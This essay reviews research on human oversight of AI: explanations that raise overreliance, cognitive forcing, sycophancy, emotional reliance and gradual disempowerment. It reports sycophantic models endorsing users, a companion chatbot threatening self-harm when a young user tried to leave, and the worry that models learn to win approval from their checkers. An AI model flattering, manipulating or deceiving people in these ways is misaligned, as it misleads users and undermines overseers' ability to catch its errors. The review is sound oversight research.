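Many researchers hoped that if an AI system explained its reasons, people would notice when the reasons were bad. In early studies, people made better decisions when they saw explanations, which seemed to confirm this. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in almost all of these studies the AI was more accurate on its own than with a person making the final decision. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people using the AI 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

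Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In two of the tasks, participants decided whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions. Participants judging reviews earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

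The goal was what the researchers call complementary performance, in which people and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. Participants who saw only the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

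But participants who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they improved accuracy in those cases by 5%, possibly because most people could see the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

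Of the three tasks, answering the law school questions is the most like using a language model today. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at the same length. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a plausible case for it. A deceptive model would presumably try to write something similar. The result suggests that such arguments can persuade people, although the researchers were not studying deception.

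Participants' preferences were a misleading guide to their accuracy. On the review tasks, the most popular explanations were written by a human expert and, when the AI was unsure, also argued for a second answer. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence score. On the law school questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. None of the explanations made participants significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone.

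In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) kept the AI's explanations but changed when people saw them. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis makes doctors stop and think. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with one that tasted similar but had less. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested what to replace and explained why.

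In three of the designs, participants had to make a first decision before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. In two simpler designs, they saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a warning when the AI was uncertain. A sixth condition had no AI. Each participant answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block, and the AI was wrong on three questions per block.

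| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |

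When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs were more than three times as likely to pick the right ingredient as people who saw the suggestion immediately, but the forcing group still did much worse than people with no AI. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy, so a company that cared only about the average would have no reason to use it.

Someone whose job is to catch rare but serious errors would care more about the cases where the AI was wrong. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 suggestions, 10 of them wrong, and people respond as they did in the experiment. They would get about one of the 10 right if they saw the suggestions immediately, and about three with forcing. Waiting 30 seconds for each suggestion would add more than eight hours of work to catch two more mistakes. That isn't worth the time for planning meals, but it is well worth it if either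 mistake could disable a hospital's computers. The real gain might be smaller, because people could become less careful when errors are so rare.

### Were the most effective designs the least liked?

Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The averages support this only weakly. Participants liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less than the simpler ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. They did rate the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Performance and ratings did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs or between the two simpler ones, so the data cannot show that the most effective design was also the least popular.

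The claim rests mainly on correlations. Participants who gave higher ratings for trust and preference did worse when the AI was wrong. Comfortable designs may make people careless, but people who trust AI may also be easier to mislead whatever the design.

The dislike was clearest among the half of participants who most enjoy demanding thought. Their average trust was 3.56 with forcing and 3.89 without it, and their average preference ratings were 3.44 and 3.75. Yet forcing helped this group more than it helped the others, whose ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of design. Participants liked working without AI least, though it gave the best results on the questions the AI got wrong. So what people like conflicts somewhat with how well they catch errors, but not for everyone, and this experiment is too small to show which design handles that conflict best.

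Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist cognitive forcing, and suggest using it only for decisions where it is likely to help. They classified the paper under "Interaction design" in the ACM's subject categories, although its main hypotheses concern decisions people make when the AI is wrong.

### What has changed with language models

Both experiments predate ChatGPT and used a text classifier and a simulated AI, so their percentages are a poor guide to how people judge a fluent answer from a 2026 model. Newer studies, such as Kaufman and Murali's with programmers, suggest that the problem persists. In Gao and colleagues' code-review study, trust and agreement with the AI peaked at different levels of explanation, which is another reason not to use a trust rating as a measure of what people will do.

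Conversation adds the problem of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Agarwal and colleagues, discussing overconfidence among users, cite a 2026 study subtitled *Sycophantic LLMs Mislead Novices in Problem-Solving Tasks*. Sycophancy could also undermine the forcing design in which people make their own decision first, because the model may simply agree if they tell it what they decided.

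*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites large experiments on sycophancy and emotional reliance from 2025 and 2026. It also presents the history of explainable AI as a warning. Researchers in that field developed technical methods on the assumption that seeing a model's reasons would help people, but later studies with human participants found that explanations could increase overreliance and worsen decisions. Bo and colleagues fear that research on AI safety and ethics will repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

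### The interface as an implementation detail

Alignment researchers also depend on human judgment, because they train models on people's choices between outputs. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) complains that these researchers often treat the interface where people make those choices as "an implementation detail". On this view, the scientific problem is how an algorithm should learn from the choices, and building the interface is routine engineering.

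Shi's counterexample is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, where a decision about the interface annotators used led to a change in the training algorithm. OpenAI asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers at a time instead of choosing between two. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so this made data collection faster. But comparisons from the same ranking are closely related, and training on them separately could lead to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples instead of a general pattern. OpenAI's researchers therefore changed the training process to handle all the comparisons for a prompt together.

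Shi divides the design of such interfaces into five parts: which outputs people see, how the system turns them into something visual, how the display responds, how people can explore it, and what form their feedback takes. He applies this framework to two interfaces he helped develop. One arranges the behaviours of a simulated agent in a circular chart, so people can compare whole groups of behaviours instead of one pair at a time. In the other, called DxHF, a language model breaks two long answers into separate claims and draws links between related ones, so annotators can see where the answers differ. The paper does not measure how much either interface improves the finished model.

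Collecting more feedback averages out the errors caused by a bad interface only if people make different mistakes and are right more often than not. The implementation-detail view therefore cannot rely on averaging when most people make the same mistake. Only 10% of the programmers who saw Kaufman and Murali's faulty list assertion recognised that it was wrong. If three such programmers judged it independently, the majority would be right with a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, and adding more programmers would make the result even worse. A model trained on these verdicts would learn that the faulty assertion was good. A better display might draw the missing information from the programmers, which no improvement to the learning algorithm could do. Accepting this does not require regarding alignment as a branch of HCI.

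New interfaces can introduce errors as well. In DxHF, a language model selects which claims to extract and fades those it rates as less relevant. If it leaves out or fades the one false claim in an answer, annotators may be more likely to miss it than if they had read the full text. Shi suggests that when outputs become too complex for people to evaluate, other models could summarise them and flag possible problems. Bansal and colleagues' results are a reason to test such tools with planted errors first, since AI help can also make people more willing to accept the AI's mistakes.

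### Where the label fits

The usability label fits research in which users are the best judges of success. For example, if people find a voice assistant hard to dismiss, it is hard to dismiss. Most of the 18 guidelines in "Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction" address matters like this, as do studies of whether an error message is easy to read.

The usability label misdescribes research on situations where users can be satisfied but wrong. Usability researchers have always counted errors, but the errors in a usability test are typically slips, such as pressing the wrong button, and the user usually notices them. When an AI gives a wrong answer, the user may never find out. An interface could be quick, pleasant and free of slips while its users approve every faulty output. Bansal and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues, and Kaufman and Murali studied this second kind of error.

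People who check an AI's work are often in a similar position to the pilots in human factors research. Their employer gives them the task and perhaps the tool, and other people suffer if they miss something. Their dislike of a 30-second wait still matters, because annoyed people find ways around safeguards, but it shouldn't decide the design. "Usability" is also too narrow for Shneiderman's framework, which covers management and independent oversight as well as interfaces. Feedback interfaces such as DxHF may be convenient for annotators, but they need a different standard because their main purpose is to produce accurate training data.

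Research can go beyond usability without addressing catastrophic risk. An experiment about carbohydrates does not address loss of control, and neither Bansal's nor Buçinca's team tested an AI that was trying to mislead anyone. "Human oversight" would describe both experiments better than either label. One way to classify a new paper is to ask which design the researchers would recommend if users preferred one but caught more errors with another. Buçinca and colleagues would recommend the one that helped users catch more errors, at least for the decisions where catching them matters most.

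## The near-term harm and responsible AI labels

Researchers need an AI system that people can use today, or a convincing simulation of one, to count how many of its mistakes people catch. Interviews and fieldwork need one too. Human-participant studies therefore mostly produce evidence about existing systems, while catastrophic-risk research often concerns systems that nobody has built. This is largely why people group human-AI interaction research with AI ethics and call it work on near-term harm.

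The two fields also grew from different kinds of evidence. According to Bo and colleagues, AI ethics gained momentum when AI systems in real use began to cause harms that researchers could document. Catastrophic-risk safety began with arguments about what a future general intelligence might do. Bo and colleagues call harms such as emotional overreliance and loss of skill "emergent, but not hypothetical", which puts the evidence for them somewhere between documented harm and arguments about future systems.

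Present-day evidence can still help us anticipate future harm. Safety researchers experiment on current models too, and they treat a model deceiving its testers as a warning about later models. A finding that people believe a current model's wrong answers could be a similar warning. It might even stay relevant longer, because human psychology doesn't change every few months as models do. But people's reactions depend on the system they are using, and they may grow warier with experience.

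### How the split became institutional

AI ethics researchers gathered around the FAccT and AIES conferences and seldom write papers with safety researchers. Companies also divided the work. Their responsible AI and "trust and safety" teams usually handle harm from products already on sale, while other staff test the most capable models for catastrophic risks. When governments took an interest in 2023, they had to decide which of these groups to consult, and the groups' disagreement became public.

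In July of that year, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, the former White House adviser, published a short piece in *Science* called *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They pointed out that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their trust and safety teams. The UK had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and called for a sociotechnical approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system's risks as part of the wider social systems it belongs to. He and Nelson argued that this approach was necessary for limiting potential dangers as well as current ones.

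In September, the UK announced a summit on the risks of "frontier AI", meaning models more capable than any then in use. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger of the University of Edinburgh objected that the government was recruiting almost only technical experts. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, they compared this to designing cars without anyone who understands drivers' bodies and behaviour. Engineers had modelled seatbelts and crash-test dummies on the average man, and women died in the resulting cars at much higher rates than men. Vallor and Luger also asked who had decided that existing systems were "low risk", and for whom.

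Another of their examples, a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, is more useful for judging the near-term label. Its designers need to know what mistakes people make when tired or distracted. The harm they want to prevent could be catastrophic, but much of the evidence would come from ordinary studies of workers. But pathogens do not plan, so the comparison is weaker for an AI that works against its overseers.

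When the summit opened on 1 November, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, said that governments should address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to individuals and communities to threats to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, did not welcome this wider definition and complained that her speech still tied policy to "safe AI".

Two weeks later, safety and ethics researchers met at Stanford. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA told them that the safety community's shared ideology had helped it build a field quickly, but at the risk of shutting out other people. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT started from one of the safety community's own arguments, that an AI system pursuing a measurable stand-in for what people want will exploit any difference between the two.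 He argued that this is also a reason to involve more people in developing AI, presumably because a small group of designers will overlook things that other people care about.

### Does extinction risk distract from present harm?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* identifies two arguments that keep the communities apart. Ethics researchers use the Distraction Argument against the safety community. It has four premises:

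1. The talent, money and political attention available for reducing AI's harms are limited.
2. Discussion of extinction draws some of these resources towards possible future harms.
3. Without that discussion, the same resources would have gone to harms that AI is already causing.
4. Present harms have the stronger claim, because they are certain and fall mostly on marginalised people, while extinction is speculative and unlikely.

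If all four are true, talking about extinction leaves people whom AI is harming now worse off.

Resources are limited at any one time, but the total can grow. A philanthropist who gives money to prevent extinction may never have considered funding work on biased hiring software. There is better evidence that talk of extinction influenced where attention went, since the UK summit focused on future models.

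The claim about what would have happened otherwise is the weakest. Lazar and Nelson describe companies funding safety while cutting trust and safety teams, but the funding need not have caused the cuts, and the companies may have wanted to save money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the argument step by step and finds it "largely unsupported", though it accepts that some distraction is possible. It mentions that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, dealt with present-day AI problems while also scrutinising proposals about future risks, which shows that a politician can do both but doesn't establish how many will.

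The last premise depends on how likely extinction is. Extinction would kill marginalised people too, so two people who care about them equally will still disagree about priorities if one puts the risk at one in a million and the other puts it at one in ten.

Some people in the safety community have the opposite worry. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht says that a popular movement built on concerns such as child safety and data centres could end up dropping existential risk. The article cites a 2025 poll in which the public ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI. Alex McCoy, a political organiser, replies that people already feel the present harms, and that these can lead them to worry about existential risk too. Both groups fear losing attention to the other, but neither has much evidence that this happens.

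The Distraction Argument also assumes that a given piece of work helps either present or future people, but not both. An experiment on whether programmers notice faulty code could help both, and if it does, funding it doesn't take money away from helping either group.

### Are sociotechnical recommendations too vague?

The second argument, which *Mind the Gap!* calls the Scoping Argument, is a complaint about AI ethics:

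1. Engineers can change a model only through something definite, such as training data, a training objective, a rule or a test.
2. Ethics researchers often recommend goals such as "justice" or "inclusivity" without translating them into any of these.
3. Engineers cannot build in a goal that nobody has translated.

The conclusion is that such recommendations are of little use to the people who make models.

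The complaint is fair about some recommendations, but researchers at the Stanford workshop described several ways to make the translation. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic had guided a model's training with a "constitution", a written set of principles that members of the public had contributed online. The model did modestly better on bias tests than one trained on principles the researchers had chosen. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind had worked with focus groups from marginalised communities in the United States to draw up rules for a model's behaviour. Vallor and Luger add that interdisciplinary teams developed tools for auditing AI and adapted red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

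*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that "safety" is also a vague word. Safety researchers made it usable by choosing problems and building benchmarks. A goal's vagueness may therefore depend more on how much engineering effort it has received than on the goal itself.

Some protections do not belong inside a model. For example, a child-welfare agency could refuse to use a risk-prediction tool until an independent auditor has checked it, and spend the money on more support for caseworkers in the meantime. This recommendation is specific, but no engineer could train it into the tool. The Scoping Argument holds only if making AI safe means changing models, which Lazar and Nelson dispute.

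By 2025, people from both sides were working on a joint programme. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge past conflict between the groups and propose research areas where their aims overlap. The contributors include Krueger and another catastrophic-risk researcher, Victoria Krakovna.

### "AI safety" in studies of young people

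HCI researchers themselves now use the term "AI safety" for present harms. In October 2026, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of children, teenagers and AI. They define "youth AI safety" as protecting young people from harm when they use AI or come into contact with it, not as preventing loss of control or extinction. They searched computing conferences for papers that mentioned young people, AI, and "safety", "risks" or "harms", and screened 735. Of the 100 they kept, 71 came from CHI, 10 from CSCW and 10 from FAccT. Saha, Yu and Wang call this literature AI safety, but the papers may not all use that term, because a paper that mentioned only "risks" could qualify.

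The studies covered chatbots, voice assistants, classroom software and tools that score families for child-protection agencies. Some of the harms were severe. One companion chatbot threatened to harm itself when a young user tried to leave. Teenagers described losing sleep, missing schoolwork, and trying and failing to stop using companion chatbots.

Saha and colleagues found 52 protective measures and recorded how far researchers had taken each one. One measure can address several risks, so they also counted the links between measures and risks, and found 80.

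| Furthest stage reached | Measures | Links between a measure and a risk | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed only | 24 | 40 | 11 |
| Designed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Implemented | 14 | 25 | 9 |
| Evaluated | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| No measure found | n/a | n/a | 5 |
| Total | 52 | 80 | 36 |

Researchers had evaluated only a quarter of the measures and fewer than a fifth of the links. They often tested technical accuracy instead of whether young people came to less harm. The difference can be large. Software trained on conversations with adults posing as minors did poorly at detecting sexual risk in teenagers' real Instagram messages.

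None of the studies tested a safeguard after giving young people time to find a way around it, although children in several of them had rephrased prompts or tricked moderation systems. Safety researchers would recognise this problem, because they also need protections that hold up when someone tries to defeat them.

The proposals included training models around children's needs, but Saha and colleagues classed none of the protections as model alignment. They write that the community that studies children "does not touch the model", and that children are not studied by the community that shapes models. They ask alignment researchers to treat sycophancy as an alignment problem as well as a product fault. Their counts cover papers from a handful of English-language venues and do not measure how common each harm is. Companies may also have tested protections without publishing the results.

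### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is hard to classify as either a near-term or a long-term harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with people giving advice. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster did. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

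Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of sycophantic chatbots. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns. Some used a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others used a less agreeable one. Afterwards, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In a separate experiment with written scenarios, telling participants that the advice came from an AI made no significant difference to these judgments.

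The experiments measured intentions after a single conversation. They also lacked a control group that received no advice, so part of the difference may come from the less agreeable chatbot talking people out of their first view. The lack of a control group matters little for a developer deciding how to train a model, since the developer is choosing between two kinds of advice.

These are present-day harms to friendships and marriages, and an AI ethics researcher could reasonably study them as such. But their likely cause is a central problem in alignment. Developers train models on people's approval, and because people approve of flattery, the models learn to flatter. A more capable model with the same training could learn subtler ways to win approval, including from the people who check its work.

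### Emotional reliance

In a large British experiment, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a safety technique to study a harm that people usually class as near-term. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* examines what happens when an AI behaves as if it wants a relationship with its user. The researchers used a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to some trait. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. They made five versions of one model this way, from cold and formal to very warm, to compare the effects of different strengths.

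They assigned 2,028 UK adults at random to one of these versions for four weeks of short weekday conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points on average. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people with cold versions.

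Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional topics. The pattern comes from trends in people's ratings and is not a clinical diagnosis. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level of warmth.

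Other evidence is less worrying. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), active users became more attached to an AI than the comparison group, but did not report significantly more dependency overall. The heaviest users showed a larger rise in withdrawal-related dependency. Harm also varies from person to person. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant was having problems in a romantic relationship, and their AI companion repeatedly blamed the participant's own emotional patterns, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy.

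The near-term label fits the subject of Kirk's experiment but little else about it. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce that critics in 2023 considered too technical. Its steering vectors come from interpretability, which studies what happens inside models. The results also expose a weakness in alignment methods, because developers usually train models on ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing.

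### Loss of skill

There is less evidence on loss of skill. Studies in Saha and colleagues' review describe children who copied AI-written stories or asked for a complete answer before trying a problem. Withholding answers did not always help. In one case, step-by-step writing support made weaker students rely on the AI more, because they could not work through all the feedback in the time they had. None of the studies followed children long enough to measure effects on their development, and none of the tools meant to withdraw help gradually was tested to see whether students came to need less of it.

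If the effect is real, its worst consequences could come later. Someone who learned to program by accepting an AI's code may be bad at judging AI code ten years later, when the AI is more capable and a missed fault could do more damage. A study of schoolchildren today would then be early evidence of how well people will oversee AI in the 2030s. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to test this.

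### Can small harms add up?

Most catastrophic-risk scenarios involve a sudden event, such as an attack or a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe that doesn't require a treacherous AI. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and fairly content. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.

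AI may also be more effective than humans at pursuing rewards that are already bad for people, such as profits from addictive content. Problems then spread because companies that grow rich from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might end up living comfortably with little say in what happens or, in a worse outcome, no longer able to secure food or energy. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe.

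This account covers both AI companions and loss of skill. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over the roles of adviser, therapist and romantic partner because it can offer unlimited patience. They say that such a culture is "not obviously bad" in itself, but that people would be less able to steer it. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills that they believe AI will soon replace.

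*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and found that 0.076%, or about one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. The risk of disempowerment was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and minimal in software development, which made up about 40% of use. These figures describe potential, and actual distortion was rarer.

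Small harms to many users add up to a large harm, but not necessarily to a loss of human influence. Road accidents injure millions of people every year without taking away their say over transport policy. To reduce human influence, small harms would have to damage the means by which people notice and correct problems.

Kirk's results suggest one way this could happen. Consumer choice pushes companies to serve people well only if people buy what is good for them, or at least what they like. If using a product makes people want it more but like it less, rising sales are no longer evidence that a company is serving its customers well. Cheng's results suggest another way, since people who are more certain they are right and less willing to make up after a quarrel may find it harder to act together.

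However, cigarettes have distorted consumer choice for more than a century, and governments still managed to restrict them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments may have less reason to protect citizens once revenue from AI profits replaces taxes on wages. Studies of chatbot users cannot test that claim, which is about economics and politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for leaving out the mechanisms that would produce such an outcome and for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

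User studies can therefore test some of the early steps in the argument, such as whether people lose skills, defer to AI or come to want what it offers. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how far disempowerment has gone, and HCI researchers have suitable methods for measuring it in individuals. These user studies would need to last much longer than Kirk's four weeks and include people who have stopped using AI, to find out whether those people regain their skills and independence.

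## The objection that better collaboration speeds adoption

Even if studies of users can give early warning of a catastrophe, the research could still do more harm than good. According to the adoption objection, research that makes AI easier to work with speeds its spread and so may raise catastrophic risk. The argument has four premises:

1. Human-AI interaction research makes AI more useful.
2. People and companies adopt AI faster when it is more useful.
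3. Faster adoption raises catastrophic risk, because governments have less time to regulate AI or because sales pay for more powerful models.
4. The research does not improve safety enough to make up for this.

If all four are true, the research makes a catastrophe more likely and so fails the marginal-effect criterion for AI safety, no matter how worried its authors are about extinction.

### Critch's scores

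The clearest source for the objection is Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, although he aimed it mainly at work that the safety community regards as its own. He gave each of ten research areas a score out of 10 for how much new contributions would help existential safety, and he calls the scores "entirely subjective". The table shows seven of the ten areas.

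| Research area | Score | Critch's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | Helps companies make products and advertisements that appeal to people |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | Helps companies put AI into use sooner |
| Training many AI agents together | 2 | Helps companies run fleets of fast-moving machines |
| Reducing side effects | 4 | Could protect bystanders, but so far deals mostly with accidents |
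| Human-robot interaction | 6 | Makes AI researchers think about real people |
| Fairness | 6 | Responds to a demand that society already makes of AI |
| Interpretability | 8 | Could help institutions that rely on AI to cooperate |

Preference learning means getting an AI system to work out what people want, for example from their choices between two outputs. Critch expects companies to use it to model consumers "just well enough" to sell them things. He makes the same complaint about alignment research in general, arguing that if it succeeds, companies will deploy powerful systems sooner and countries will have less time to agree on treaties about them. He still sees some value in studying preference learning, because a machine has to understand people's wish to go on existing in order to respect it.

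He gives human-robot interaction a 6 for a different reason. He would like most AI researchers to move into the field, because they would then have to think regularly about people's desires and vulnerabilities. He puts the chance of this shift at more than 1% if 100 more researchers worked towards it. He also thinks the field is instructive because a robot's possible movements are too complex for the people around it to follow consciously, and humanity may be in the same position with future AI. His one reservation is that some researchers in the field study how to deceive people.

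Critch faults preference learning for its effect on products but praises human-robot interaction for its effect on researchers. Robots that are easier to work with would presumably sell faster too, but he does not consider this. The two areas also overlap. One of the nine papers he lists as examples of human-robot interaction is about learning people's preferences for how a robot should handle objects. Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher, is an author of seven of those nine papers and of three of the six he lists under preference learning. It is hard to believe that her work deserves a 6 under one heading and a 1 under the other. The scores are more useful as a judgment of the two research cultures than as a guide to any particular study.

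### The replies to Critch

In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop preference learning, questioned Critch's account of how companies decide when to release a product. They were discussing robustness, but the argument about preference learning has the same form. If a company releases a system once its reliability reaches 90 out of 100, research on reliability brings the release forward, but the public still gets a system that scores 90.

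Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 150. Without the research, the system might score 80 for reliability and 70 for speed at release, and with the research it might score 85 and 65. The release may still come earlier, but the product is more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in practice that he treats it as the only factor, so progress "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier". He added that the research did little direct good, but that he wasn't telling anyone to be afraid of it.

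Both accounts assume that the company can see the quality that the research improves. A company soon learns that its product crashes, but it may never learn that customers are approving faulty code, because the customers don't know either. If no company is delaying a product because of this problem, research that helps people catch the faults won't lead to an earlier release. The objection therefore seems weaker for research on catching errors than for research on making AI pleasant or dependable.

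A commenter called Nisan argued instead that companies have an incentive to release badly aligned AI anyway, and that better techniques would make it easier to demand that companies use them. This draws on Critch's view that lawmakers rarely require what looks technically impossible, so researchers can make a requirement politically realistic by showing in advance how to meet it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, applied this to preference learning. If the public demands that chatbots never trick people into thinking they are human, someone has to turn that demand into a training signal, and preference learning methods can do so.

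The same reasoning supports experiments on oversight. A law can require a person to approve an AI system's decisions, but a regulator can't sensibly require that person to catch, say, 80% of serious errors until researchers have shown how to measure and reach that rate.

These exchanges reflected a disagreement about where the danger lies. Critch worried most about many people and AI systems interacting. He doubted that giving everyone a more obedient AI would help, and thought it might even add to political instability and competition. Christiano and Shah worried more about single systems doing things nobody wants, a risk they thought better control of each system would directly reduce. Someone who shares their worry could accept everything Critch predicted about faster releases and still score preference learning well above 1.

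### Warnings about side effects

Six months earlier, Critch and Krueger (2020) had given a more cautious version of the warning in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They separated the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment, without ranking research directions. Learning how one AI system can serve one person should help researchers who study large groups of people and systems. But a company could also sell that result immediately, and millions of such systems might then be interacting before anyone had studied what happens when they do.

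Critch and Krueger list four possible side effects of research that helps one person delegate to one AI. Developers racing each other may become more willing to deploy their systems. People may lose abilities they no longer use. Methods that work on weak systems may give false confidence about strong ones. For example, switching a machine off is a good remedy unless it runs the food supply or can stop people from reaching the switch. Finally, AI may spread before society understands how the systems will affect each other.

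Each of these could follow from a successful study of human-AI interaction, yet the same report asks for such studies. It proposes finding out which features of an explanation people instinctively prefer and which improve their judgment. It says the purpose of explanations is "to inform human users, never to appease or convince them", because a system that learns to convince people will deceive them whenever it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues later tested something similar by measuring whether explanations led people to accept wrong answers.

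Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* raises a related worry about capability externalities, and it too uses preference learning as an example. Companies train language models on users' preferences across tasks such as summarising and writing code, and "users prefer smarter models", so a method that supposedly teaches human values may mostly teach competence. The paper's checklist for researchers counts gains in helpfulness and in following clear instructions as evidence against a project. In a series of posts on "pragmatic AI safety", Hendrycks and a co-author recommend teaching models about lasting values such as wellbeing and impartiality instead of preferences between film recommendations or summaries.

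Most human-AI interaction experiments pass this test easily because they don't change the model. A 30-second wait before an answer appears doesn't make the model better at reasoning. Hendrycks and Mazeika even include alarm fatigue, a standard HCI topic, among the risks that safety research should reduce. Alarm fatigue occurs when operators see so many warnings that they start to ignore them. Interfaces for collecting feedback, such as Shi's DxHF, are an exception, since better feedback can produce a more capable model.

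A study could also create a capability externality by speeding up the spread of AI, even if it involves no work on a model. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered whether safety work might create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They answered that many companies had no credible safety effort that could falsely reassure them, but that researchers should watch for the problem in future. That answer is less comforting now that the leading developers all publish safety frameworks.

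### Does interaction research make AI more useful?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best summary of the experiments. It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

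| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
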